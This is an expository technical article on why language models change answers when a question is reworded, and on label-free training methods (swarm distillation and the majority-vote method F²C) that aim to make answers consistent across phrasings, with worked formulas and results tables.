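# Training language models to answer consistently by majority vote across phrasings, without labels

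## Why wording changes a model's answer, and how consistency is measured

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to change its answer when the wording or layout of a question changes but its meaning does not. Researchers have recorded it in small open models and in large commercial ones. It matters to users, who cannot know which wording will get the right answer, and to anyone who compares models by their test scores. Older remedies require people to search for a wording that performs well, or to label questions with correct answers and train the model on them. A newer approach needs no labels. It puts each question to the model in many phrasings, takes the most common answer, and trains the model to give that answer under every phrasing. In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2026), Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues turn this idea into a training method called F²C.

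In an invented example, a model reads the sentence "Maria sold her bicycle to a neighbour last spring" and must decide whether "Maria once owned a bicycle" follows from it. The model gets this question in three prompt templates, each a fixed wording into which a question and its answer options go.

| Prompt template | Answer options | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| {sentence 1} Does it follow that {sentence 2}? | Yes / No | Yes |
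| {sentence 1} Going by that passage, is this claim true or false: {sentence 2} | True / False | False |
| Premise: {sentence 1} Hypothesis: {sentence 2} Relation: | Entailment / No entailment | Entailment |

"Yes" and "Entailment" both mean that the second sentence follows, and "False" means that it does not, so the model has contradicted itself. Two of the three templates agree, which is a strict majority (more than half). F²C would therefore use "follows" as the training target for all three templates, including the one that produced "False". It has no label to confirm that "follows" is correct, and the majority may be wrong.

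Putting a single word of the prompt in capitals can change a model's answer. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of four animals does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. The model correctly chose dogs when the template contained the word "Answers", but chose chickens when the word was written "ANSWERS".

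To see what had changed inside the model, Qin and colleagues split its score for the correct answer into a sum of contributions, one for each group of words in the question and its options. The capitals in the template barely changed the contribution of the pair "lay, eggs", which went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the contribution of "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs", the group that carries the question's negation, fell from 0.52 to −0.06. This describes the change more than it explains it, since any function of the words can be split this way, and it leaves open why capitals in the template should affect that group. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important contributions reversed their sign or changed their size by more than a factor of two.

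### Prompt sensitivity in recent models

Researchers disagree on whether larger models are less sensitive to wording. Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models and found lower sensitivity in larger models, in models with instruction tuning, and in prompts that include worked examples. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, found no such improvement with size in the Llama-2 chat models. They prepared ten paraphrases of each user request in a set and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with its own. Between the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model, the average win rate rose from 19.5% to 29.2%, and the standard deviation across wordings rose from 13.3 to 15.6 points. The largest model won 54.9% of comparisons with the best wording of each request and 9.4% with the worst. Part of the rise in standard deviation may be arithmetic,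 because the win rate of a model that seldom wins has little room to vary. The results are also hard to compare directly, because Qin and colleagues measured the internal contributions, while Cao, Cai and colleagues measured the quality of finished answers.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and several open models on eight standard benchmarks, altered in ways that preserve meaning. A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, and for some models such changes accounted for up to half of the variance in correctness. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, typos and spacing errors lowered average accuracy by up to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, by 5.7 for GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and by no more than 1.2 for any of the six open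 models. F²C trains on alternative instructions and answer words, which are closer to paraphrases than to typos, so it addresses the kind of change that lowers average accuracy less.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of consistency, though, because answers that improve under a new wording cancel out answers that get worse. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models. Accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) both on the original wording and by majority vote over all wordings. Yet for 23% of the questions, the verdict on the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the majority verdict.

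*Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, a follow-up by the same group (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), counted the questions that a model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. For the median model, these made up 55% of TruthfulQA, 37% of the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and 20–24% of two mathematics benchmarks and a tool-use benchmark. The share was 6% on SimpleQA, where most models fail most questions regardless of wording. Each question was tested in about seven to ten wordings, and adding more could only raise these shares.

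To test whether ordinary randomness in text generation could explain the inconsistency, the group sampled answers to the same wording repeatedly and compared them with answers to different wordings. Answers disagreed more often across different wordings in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, for instance, Qwen-3 8B gave contradictory answers in 6.6% of repeated samples and in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings.

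Two models with the same benchmark score can differ in how consistently they answer across wordings, which a score from a single wording cannot show. On MMLU, the average accuracies of LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B over different wordings are within 0.1 points of each other. When each model is given five wordings of a question, LLaMA-3 8B is right on all five more often, by 10.0 points, while LLaMA-3.1 8B is right at least once more often, by 9.3 points. LLaMA-3.1 8B is therefore the better choice for someone who can check an answer and ask again, and LLaMA-3 8B for someone who feeds answers straight into another program.

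Changing the form of the answer is a harder test than rewording the question. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice items as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. The open model GLM4-9B solved 12% of the items in all four forms. The other 88% include items it could not solve in any form.

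F²C starts from a similar finding in a small model. It mainly tests Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters. Hejabi and colleagues scored the model on eleven datasets, with 4 to 15 templates for each, using F1, a measure of classification quality that here runs from 0 to 100. The interquartile range of F1 across templates (the distance between the lower and upper quartiles) averaged 13.53 points over the datasets and exceeded 15 points in five of them. Two people who each picked a template at random could easily get scores ten points apart.

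### How a model's answer becomes a score

All eleven datasets are classification tasks, so each question has a short, fixed list of possible labels. The templates come from the Public Pool of Prompts, a community collection. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) prints many of them in an appendix, each with an input template, a target template and sometimes a list of answer choices. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the earlier label-free method called swarm distillation, illustrates these parts with a sentiment task. In one template, the question is whether a sentence is positive or negative, and the answer words are "Positive" and "Negative". Another template uses "Good" and "Bad". Both pairs of words stand for the task's same two labels, and the majority vote is taken over labels,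 so "Positive" and "Good" count as the same vote.

Hejabi and colleagues do not let the model write an answer and then read it. They compute how probable the model finds each of the offered answers. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that under template v the answer for label c consists of T tokens y₁, …, y_T, and write x for the question as the template renders it. The score of that answer is its length-normalised log-likelihood, the average log-probability per token:

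LL(v, c) = (1/T) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The score averages log-probability over an answer's tokens because total probability favours short answers. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.3, and another is three tokens with probability 0.6 each. The longer option has a total probability of 0.6³ = 0.216, which is lower than 0.3. But its average log-probability per token is log 0.6 = −0.51, compared with log 0.3 = −1.20 for the shorter option, so the longer option scores higher.

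A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities over the labels:

π(v, c) = exp(LL(v, c)) / Σₖ exp(LL(v, k))

where k runs over all the labels. The label with the highest π is the template's vote. If "Yes" scores −0.4 and "No" scores −0.9, the softmax gives 0.62 to "Yes" and 0.38 to "No". If another template offers "True" and "False" and the scores are −1.1 and −0.8, "True" gets 0.43 and the vote flips. Zhou and colleagues use the same scheme without the division by T: they take the total probability of each answer and divide by the sum over all answers.

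Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from log-likelihood scoring and from rigid matching of answer strings. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On the science exam ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

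Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, isolate the effect more cleanly. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so the training data covered the same facts. On ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, the one-billion-parameter English model led by 5.3 points under raw log-likelihood. Averaging per token widened the lead to 8.0 points, but the lead vanished when the models wrote out their answers (33.1% against 33.2%). Length normalisation therefore does not remove the dependence on exact answer wording, and here the per-token average, which F²C uses, made it worse.

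Still, the artefact explanation accounts for less than Hua and colleagues conclude. They also had people mark Gemma-2's written answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 86% of the questions, so wording changed it at least once for the other 14%, even though this was the model and benchmark where the standard deviation had shrunk to half a point. On the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, the verdict was unanimous for 52%. Faghih's group also still found flips on factual questions when models answered in free form and language models graded the answers. Model judges are sensitive to wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when the judge's instructions were reworded, models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts on a test of factual correctness, although the judge's agreement with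 people barely fell.

Log-likelihood scoring probably exaggerates the swings in average scores, but the instability in individual answers seems real. Hejabi and colleagues train and evaluate F²C with log-likelihoods of fixed answer words. Some of the inconsistency they set out to reduce may therefore come from the scoring, and some of any improvement may come from the model adapting to each template's answer words. That part of the improvement would be less useful to someone who reads free-text answers.

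### The tools of label-free training

A pseudo-label is a training target that comes from the model rather than a human annotator. The standard way to train towards a target is to minimise cross-entropy. For a single target answer, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer, so lowering it raises the probability.

Cross-entropy with a pseudo-label works on each template separately. To compare templates with each other, one needs a distance between probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is

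KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ p(k) × log(p(k) / q(k))

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal, and it depends on the order in which they are compared. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) does not depend on order. It is the mean KL divergence of each distribution from the average of all the distributions. Suppose one template gives two labels the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.23 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, and the JSD is 0.06. Both templates vote for the same label, so counting votes would show perfect agreement. The divergences also measure the difference in confidence, and training with a loss based on them can reduce that difference.

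Both Zhou and colleagues and Hejabi and colleagues train only a small add-on to the model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A network stores most of what it has learned in large weight matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds a correction, so that the network computes with W + αBA, where α is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices. Training changes only the entries of B and A. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a correction of rank 16, the setting in F²C, this means about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. One reason to use LoRA is to save computation. Another, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that freezing the original weights makes a model that trains on its own answers less likely to forget what it knew or to drift into giving one answer to everything.

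### Measuring agreement and quality

Observed agreement, written P_o, is the chance that two randomly chosen templates give the same answer to the same question. Let V be the number of templates and n(i, c) the number of them that vote for label c on question i. The agreement on that question is

P_i = Σ_c n(i, c) × (n(i, c) − 1) / (V × (V − 1))

and P_o is the average of P_i over all questions. The denominator counts ordered pairs of different templates, and the numerator counts the pairs that agree. If ten templates split 7 to 3, the seven form 7 × 6 = 42 agreeing pairs and the three form 3 × 2 = 6, out of 10 × 9 = 90. So P_i = 48/90 = 0.53. The figure is lower than most people would guess for a 70% majority. A 9-to-1 split gives 0.80, and an even split gives 0.44.

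With ten templates and two labels, agreement cannot fall below 0.44, however inconsistent the model is, but with four templates and four labels it can fall to zero. A P_o of 0.5 therefore means different things on different datasets, so comparisons make sense only on the same dataset with the same templates, such as before and after training.

Other groups use nearly the same measure. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports one minus the sum of squared vote shares, which is the chance that two randomly drawn answers disagree when the same wording can be drawn twice. For the 7-to-3 split that is 0.42, against 0.47 for 1 − P_i. In Romanou and colleagues' analysis, the variance due to wording is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of wordings that a model answers correctly. If answers are labelled only "correct" or "incorrect", this variance is exactly half the disagreement rate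 in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Results from these papers are therefore easier to compare than the measures' different names suggest.

Agreement takes no account of correctness, so Hejabi and colleagues also report F1. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's votes for it that are right, recall is the share of its true cases that the model finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

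Depending on the dataset, F1 refers to one designated label (binary F1) or to the average over all labels (macro F1). Each template v gets its own score F1ᵥ. Two summaries follow, the mean F1 and the standard deviation, σ of F1:

mean F1 = (1/V) × Σᵥ F1ᵥ

σ of F1 = √( (1/V) × Σᵥ (F1ᵥ − mean F1)² )

Some earlier studies instead reported the gap between the best and worst templates. Hejabi and colleagues avoid this measure because it depends on only two templates, and one badly written template can inflate it.

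The untrained Qwen model's scores on four of the datasets show why all three numbers are necessary. The task in RTE is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In WiC, it is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. In HellaSwag, it is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in CB, a very small dataset, it is to decide whether a text commits its speaker to a claim.

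| Dataset | Templates | Labels | Mean F1 | σ of F1 | P_o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 10 | 2 | 77.90 | 4.12 | 85.08 |
| WiC | 10 | 2 | 11.45 | 17.53 | 85.00 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 4 | 35.43 | 2.20 | 50.89 |
| CB | 15 | 3 | 31.70 | 19.46 | 46.73 |

On HellaSwag the four templates score within a few points of each other, but two templates agree on a given question only about half the time, because they get different questions right. The σ of F1 doesn't capture this inconsistency. The model's answers agree across templates equally often on RTE and WiC, but they are mostly right on RTE, while the F1 on WiC is only 11. Half of the WiC questions have the answer "same sense", so a score that low almost certainly means that the model hardly ever gives that answer under most templates.

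### Why agreement alone proves little

The WiC result is a mild form of collapse. A fully collapsed model gives the same answer to every question, so it agrees with itself perfectly (P_o = 1). This useless behavior earns the maximum reward under any training method that rewards only agreement. A rise in P_o therefore doesn't show whether the model is becoming more consistent across phrasings or just giving the same answer regardless of the question.

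Zhou and colleagues respond with a different statistic, Fleiss' kappa, which psychologists developed to measure agreement between human raters. Kappa asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Let q(c) be the share of all votes, over all questions and templates, that go to label c. If every template voted at random in these proportions, two templates would agree with probability

P_e = Σ_c q(c)²

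and kappa is the observed excess over this chance level as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

If a model with two labels has an observed agreement of 0.92 and its votes divide evenly between the labels, P_e = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and κ = 0.42/0.5 = 0.84. If one label takes 95% of the votes, P_e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and κ = 0.015/0.095 = 0.16. In the second case, nearly all of the agreement is what one would expect from templates that produce the same label regardless of the question. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, κ fell steadily whenever a model collapsed. Computing κ doesn't require correct answers, so they also use it to decide when to stop training.

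Hejabi and colleagues report raw agreement instead of kappa. They cite the known paradox that kappa depends heavily on how common each label is, apart from how well the raters agree. Suppose the correct answer to 95% of the questions in a dataset is "no", and the model gets most of them right. Its votes will be as lopsided as those of a model close to collapse, and with an agreement of 0.92 its kappa will be the same 0.16. Kappa is calculated only from the votes, so it cannot show whether the dataset is skewed or the model is degenerate.

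Skew also distorts the measurement of progress. Suppose agreement rises from 0.92 to 0.96 while the vote shares stay fixed. Kappa rises from 0.84 to 0.92 with balanced labels, but from 0.16 to 0.58 with the 95% skew. The same gain in agreement produces a kappa gain about five times as large on the skewed dataset, which makes an average of kappa over eleven datasets hard to interpret.

Each measure suits the paper that uses it. Kappa is better for someone who has no labels and needs to notice when training is going wrong, because a false alarm on a skewed dataset does less harm than a missed collapse. Raw agreement (P_o) is easier to read and to average, but it is safe only alongside a measure of correctness such as F1, which requires labelled test questions. Judged by P_o alone, the Qwen model would appear to do as well on WiC as on RTE.

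## Making phrasings agree without choosing an answer

One way to make templates agree is to train a model to match its own predictions across them, without deciding which answer is right. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2022 with swarm distillation. Distillation normally trains one model to reproduce another model's output probabilities. Swarm distillation instead uses the same model's probabilities under different templates, so each template is both a teacher and a student.

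A training step starts with an unlabelled question. The program inserts it into all the templates and computes the model's probabilities over the labels under each one. It then shuffles these predictions at random, so that each template gets the prediction of another (or, by chance, its own) as its target. For a teacher template i and a student template j, the loss on one question is

L(i, j) = −Σ_c q(i, c) × log p(j, c)

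Here q(i, c) is the probability of label c under the teacher template, scaled so that the probabilities of all labels add up to one, and p(j, c) is the raw probability that the model writes the student template's answer words for c. The loss is cross-entropy with a target spread over several labels. Because p is not scaled, minimizing the loss also raises the total probability of the offered answers. For example, if the model gives "Yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.04, the other 0.90 goes to other text, and training toward a target of 0.6 and 0.4 raises both probabilities.

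Training lowers a loss by following its gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight. Zhou and colleagues block the gradient through the teacher by treating q as a fixed number, so an update moves the student towards the teacher and not the reverse. Earlier work found that blocking the gradient through one side of such a loss helps prevent collapse. The teacher still changes between updates because the same weights produce both predictions.

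### Why every template moves towards the average

Hejabi and colleagues prove that a student with many teachers is in effect learning from a single one, the average of them all. Let q₁, …, q_V be the teachers' distributions over the labels, q̄ their average, and p the student's distribution. Then

(1/V) × Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ p) = KL(q̄ ‖ p) + (1/V) × Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ q̄)

The proof splits the logarithm inside each KL term:

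log(qᵢ / p) = log(qᵢ / q̄) + log(q̄ / p)

We multiply both sides by qᵢ, sum over the labels and average over the teachers. The first part becomes the last term of the identity. In the second part, log(q̄ / p) is the same for every teacher, so averaging the qᵢ in front of it gives q̄, and the sum is KL(q̄ ‖ p). The last term of the identity does not contain p, so changing the student cannot affect it.

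The same holds for swarm distillation's cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher. The shuffle pairs each template with every teacher equally often, so the average is unweighted.

Suppose three templates give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to the label "follows", for an average of 0.6. The table compares three possible positions for a student.

| Student's probability of "follows" | Mean KL from the three teachers | KL from their average | Constant |
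|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The loss is lowest when all three templates give "follows" a probability of 0.6. If "follows" is correct, training improves the third template's prediction but makes the other two less confident in the right answer. The average can also differ from the majority vote. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, two of the three templates vote for "follows", but the average is 0.43, so averaging selects the other label.

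*Residual Trajectory Distillation for Generative Retrieval* (2026) derives the same identity for search systems in which several relevant items supply different targets for one query. It identifies the constant as the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence of the teachers, which equals the entropy (uncertainty) of their average minus their average entropy. This divergence cannot be negative, so the averaged target is never more certain than its teachers on average.

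With a blurred target, templates can have nearly identical distributions and still vote for different answers. If two templates give one of two possible answers probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.0008, yet their top answers differ. Swarm distillation can therefore bring the distributions closer together and still lower the observed agreement P_o.

The identity gives the direction of a single update with the teachers held fixed. It does not determine the final result of training, because the teachers also change and all questions share the same weights.

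### The results of 2022

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on the three-billion-parameter version of T0, a model trained on many tasks written as prompts, though not on the tasks in this test. They used eleven datasets and a pool of templates that Hejabi and colleagues later adopted. Their main measure was ensemble accuracy, which is how often the most probable label is right after averaging the distributions from all templates.

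In the table, "self-distillation" is a control that trains the model on each template using only its prediction from that template, and κ is Fleiss' kappa before and after swarm distillation. ANLI has three rounds of difficult entailment questions. In COPA and Story Cloze, the model picks the more plausible of two continuations, and in Winogrande and WSC, it identifies what a blank or a pronoun refers to.

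| Dataset | T0-3B | Self-distillation | Swarm distillation | κ before | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 64.6 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 0.644 | 0.662 |
| CB | 46.4 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 0.440 | 0.254 |
| ANLI R1 | 34.6 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 0.221 | 0.145 |
| ANLI R2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 37.9 | 0.189 | 0.156 |
| ANLI R3 | 34.7 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 0.170 | 0.177 |
| COPA | 78.0 | 82.3 | 82.7 | 0.586 | 0.699 |
| HellaSwag | 27.8 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 0.164 | 0.402 |
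| Story Cloze | 86.5 | 89.6 | 87.3 | 0.765 | 0.862 |
| Winogrande | 50.9 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 0.396 | 0.509 |
| WSC | 69.2 | 69.2 | 58.3 | 0.255 | 0.462 |
| WiC | 50.3 | 50.3 | 55.4 | 0.398 | 0.517 |

Ensemble accuracy rose on nine of the eleven datasets, including by 10.6 points on RTE, and fell by 10.9 points on WSC. Some of the gains are tiny. CB has fewer than 60 evaluation questions, so its 1.2-point gain amounts to less than one question.

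Part of the improvement does not come from agreement between templates. In the self-distillation control, the distribution already matches itself, so the loss as written does not directly shift probability from one label to another and mainly raises the probability of the offered answer words. This control still gained 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.4 for swarm distillation. It accounts for nearly all of swarm distillation's gain on COPA and most of it on HellaSwag, and it did better on Story Cloze.

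The evidence for learning from other templates comes mostly from RTE and WiC, where the control gained almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues tuned their training settings on RTE's validation set, the same questions on which they report the ten-point gain, so that figure may be too high. They kept those settings for the other datasets, so the five-point gain on WiC is better evidence.

Training on ten unlabelled questions was enough to clearly beat the untrained model on WiC and ANLI R2, and the gains levelled off at about four templates on the two datasets where Zhou and colleagues varied the number. Unlabelled questions from two other datasets, MNLI and QNLI, also helped in most cases. Training directly on the unlabelled evaluation questions worked about as well as using separate ones. In single runs with the 11-billion-parameter T0, ensemble accuracy rose on all four datasets tested, from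 34.4% to 45.0% on HellaSwag and by 1.9 to 4.9 points on the others.

### Collapse and the decision when to stop

Swarm distillation did more harm than good without a good stopping point. Zhou and colleagues trained either all the weights or only a LoRA add-on, each with and without their stopping rule. The last column shows ensemble accuracy averaged over all eleven datasets.

| Training | RTE | CB | WSC | Average |
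|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (T0-3B) | 64.6 | 46.4 | 69.2 | 52.4 |
| All weights | 59.6 | 8.9 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| LoRA | 54.0 | 44.6 | 36.5 | 49.3 |
| All weights, stopping rule | 75.8 | 35.7 | 71.2 | 53.7 |
| LoRA, stopping rule | 75.2 | 47.6 | 58.3 | 54.8 |

They inspected the predictions of the model with all weights trained and found that it had collapsed on almost every dataset. It scored 8.9% on CB, far below the one third expected from random guessing among three labels, which is consistent with always giving a rare label. LoRA made collapse less frequent, but without the stopping rule the average was still below that of the untrained model.

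The loss cannot be used to decide when to stop training, because it is lowest at collapse. Zhou and colleagues instead save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and compute κ for each on the unlabelled training questions. They keep the checkpoint after which κ only falls, which in most runs is the one with the highest κ.

This rule failed on WSC, where κ rose from 0.255 to 0.462 at the selected checkpoint but accuracy fell by 11 points. κ rises when templates come to agree on answers, even wrong ones, as long as those answers vary across questions. When Zhou and colleagues used labels to pick the best checkpoint, swarm distillation beat the untrained model on all eleven datasets, including WSC. On CB and the first two ANLI rounds, κ fell but ensemble accuracy rose.

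Newer models can still collapse. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a medical image model, on pairs of rephrased yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Their first loss was the KL divergence between the two answers, averaged over both directions. Within one pass through the training data, the model answered "Yes" to every question and its accuracy fell to chance, even though they trained only LoRA weights. After they added a cross-entropy term for the correct answer, the share of questions on which rephrasing flipped the answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy stayed about level (84.2% before, 82.3% after).

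Sadanandan and Behzadan's experiment shows how quickly consistency training without supervision can collapse, and it supports using labels or something else to tie the shared answer to the question. But they go too far in calling collapse a fundamental limitation of such training, since Zhou and colleagues used early stopping to improve on T0 without labels.

### Two later tests

Cao and colleagues applied swarm distillation to open-ended requests. They paraphrased 10,000 training prompts and trained Llama-2-chat models to answer one paraphrase with the response the model had given to another. κ needs a fixed list of labels, so they devised a different stopping rule. For each response, they computed the average log-probability per token under every paraphrase and took the standard deviation across paraphrases. This spread fell at first, and they stopped training where it began to rise.

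They also tested voting without training. At each step, the model averages its next-token probabilities over all the paraphrases and chooses the next token from that average, so every paraphrase gets the same response. The scores are win rates against GPT-4, in percent.

| Model | Method | Worst wording | Average | Best wording | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Untrained | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 | 13.32 |
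| 7B | Distillation | 3.89 | 19.31 | 40.27 | 12.72 |
| 7B | Voting | 22.35 | 22.35 | 22.35 | – |
| 13B | Untrained | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 | 16.25 |
| 13B | Distillation | 5.99 | 22.09 | 47.78 | 14.30 |
| 13B | Voting | 17.26 | 17.26 | 17.26 | – |
| 70B | Untrained | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 | 15.61 |
| 70B | Distillation | 7.99 | 26.44 | 50.15 | 14.83 |
| 70B | Voting | 31.36 | 31.36 | 31.36 | – |

Distillation reduced the spread and the average score in all three models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the average fell by 9% and the standard deviation by 5%, so the smaller spread may reflect lower scores. The score on the worst wording, which Cao and colleagues most wanted to improve, fell in two of the three models. They suspect that the models overfitted to their own outputs, which may be noisier or poorer than the original training data.

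Voting beat the average wording in two models and lost 6.7 points in the third. Voting uses an average over wordings directly, so an averaged target is not always bad, and some of the damage from distillation probably came from the training. The comparison is loose, though, because distillation copied whole responses while voting averaged token by token. Voting also multiplies the compute for every response by the number of paraphrases, which training is supposed to avoid.

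Hejabi and colleagues ran swarm distillation as a baseline on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using the same eleven datasets as Zhou and colleagues. On average, P_o fell by 0.38 points, mean F1 rose by 1.40 and σ of F1 fell by 0.47. P_o changed much more on some individual datasets, rising by about six points on Winogrande and WiC and falling by about six on CB and WSC. F1 rose on only five datasets, and Winogrande's gain of 7.87 accounted for half of the average improvement.

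### Why the three studies disagree

The gains in answer quality in the two classification studies are more similar than their headline results suggest. Zhou and colleagues' headline measure is ensemble accuracy, which scores all the templates together, while the later study uses mean F1, which averages the scores of individual templates. Zhou and colleagues also report the accuracy of the median template, which is closer to what someone with a single prompt would get. It rose by 2.0 points on average, not far from the later study's gain of 1.40 points of F1, although accuracy and F1 are different scales. In both studies, about half of the gain came from a single dataset.

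The two studies differ more on agreement between phrasings. κ rose on eight datasets for T0, while P_o rose on only four for Qwen. The different measures may explain part of this gap, since κ can rise when a model spreads its votes more evenly over the labels, even if P_o does not. In both studies, consistency fell on CB and the first two ANLI rounds. These datasets have three labels and 15 templates each, and both models do poorly on them before this training, so the average includes many weak teachers.

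The starting models also left different amounts of room for improvement. T0-3B was close to chance on HellaSwag, Winogrande and WiC, and some of its gains there may have come from learning to use the offered answer words. Open-ended requests pose a different problem, because a free-text response can be good or bad in many ways, and copying it also copies its flaws. When there are only two to four labels, the prediction from one template can exactly match the average of its teachers' predictions.

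Finally, the studies stopped training by different rules. Hejabi and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest F1 on labelled validation questions, which protects against the kind of bad checkpoint that was selected by κ on WSC. F1 on WSC rose by 3.67 points in their run, whereas accuracy fell by 10.9 points in the earlier run. The losses they compare use no labels, but they chose the checkpoint with labels, so their scores are probably somewhat better than a user without any labels could expect. None of the three studies varies the model, the task, the measure and the stopping rule one at a time, so how much each one matters is unknown.

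## When the majority answer is a trustworthy label

Swarm distillation trains the model towards an average of its predictions across templates, which can make it less certain on all of them. Majority voting instead trains the model to give the majority answer on every template. When that answer is wrong, the model learns to give it even on templates where it was originally right.

The most common answer is probably correct if a typical template gives the right answer more often than not, and if errors scatter over different answers while correct answers coincide. Hejabi and colleagues rely mostly on the second assumption, for which they cite earlier work. Each assumption fails on at least one of their eleven datasets.

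### The jury calculation

The mathematics goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Take an odd number V of voters who err independently, each right with probability p. The chance that more than half of them are right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(V, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(V − k), summed over all k above V/2

where C(V, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of V. With 15 templates that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time. At 70% each it is right 95% of the time, and at 40% each only 21%. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters have, good or bad.

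Independence matters a great deal here. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, models voters whose errors are correlated. Each question gets its own probability π that a voter answers it correctly, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and the voters then answer independently with that probability. The correlation ρ between two voters is the variance of π divided by p(1 − p). At ρ = 0, every question is equally hard. At ρ = 1, all voters are right on some questions and all are wrong on the rest. For three voters, the model gives

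P(majority right) = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

so the gain over a single voter disappears as ρ approaches 1.

The next table applies the same model to 15 voters. It also lists the number of effective votes, V / (1 + (V − 1)ρ). This formula comes from survey statistics, and Kohli (2026) applies it to panels of language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

| Correlation ρ | Effective votes | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
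|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% |

A correlation of 0.2 already removes two thirds of the benefit. It also softens the damage when the voters are usually wrong.

Zhang's data come close to the bottom row. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily "buy" or "sell" calls on 24 large stocks, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same average accuracy. The errors were correlated because, when all three models made a call on the same stock in a calm market, all three calls were "buy" 97% of the time, so they were all right if the price rose and all wrong if it fell.

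### Why templates of one model are correlated voters

The same network answers every template, so a gap in its knowledge or a misconception in its training data affects all the answers. Questions also differ in difficulty. An average accuracy of 60% could mean that 60% of the templates produce the right answer to each question, or that all of them produce the right answer to 60% of the questions. Majority voting corrects every error in the first case but none in the second, where all the templates fail on the same questions.

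The untrained Qwen model's scores give a rough estimate of the correlation ρ. With two labels, two templates disagree when exactly one is right. If both have accuracy p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). On Story Cloze, the mean F1 is 85.35 and the observed agreement is 85.24%. Treating F1 as accuracy gives ρ ≈ 0.41, and the same calculation gives 0.38 on COPA and 0.37 on Winogrande.

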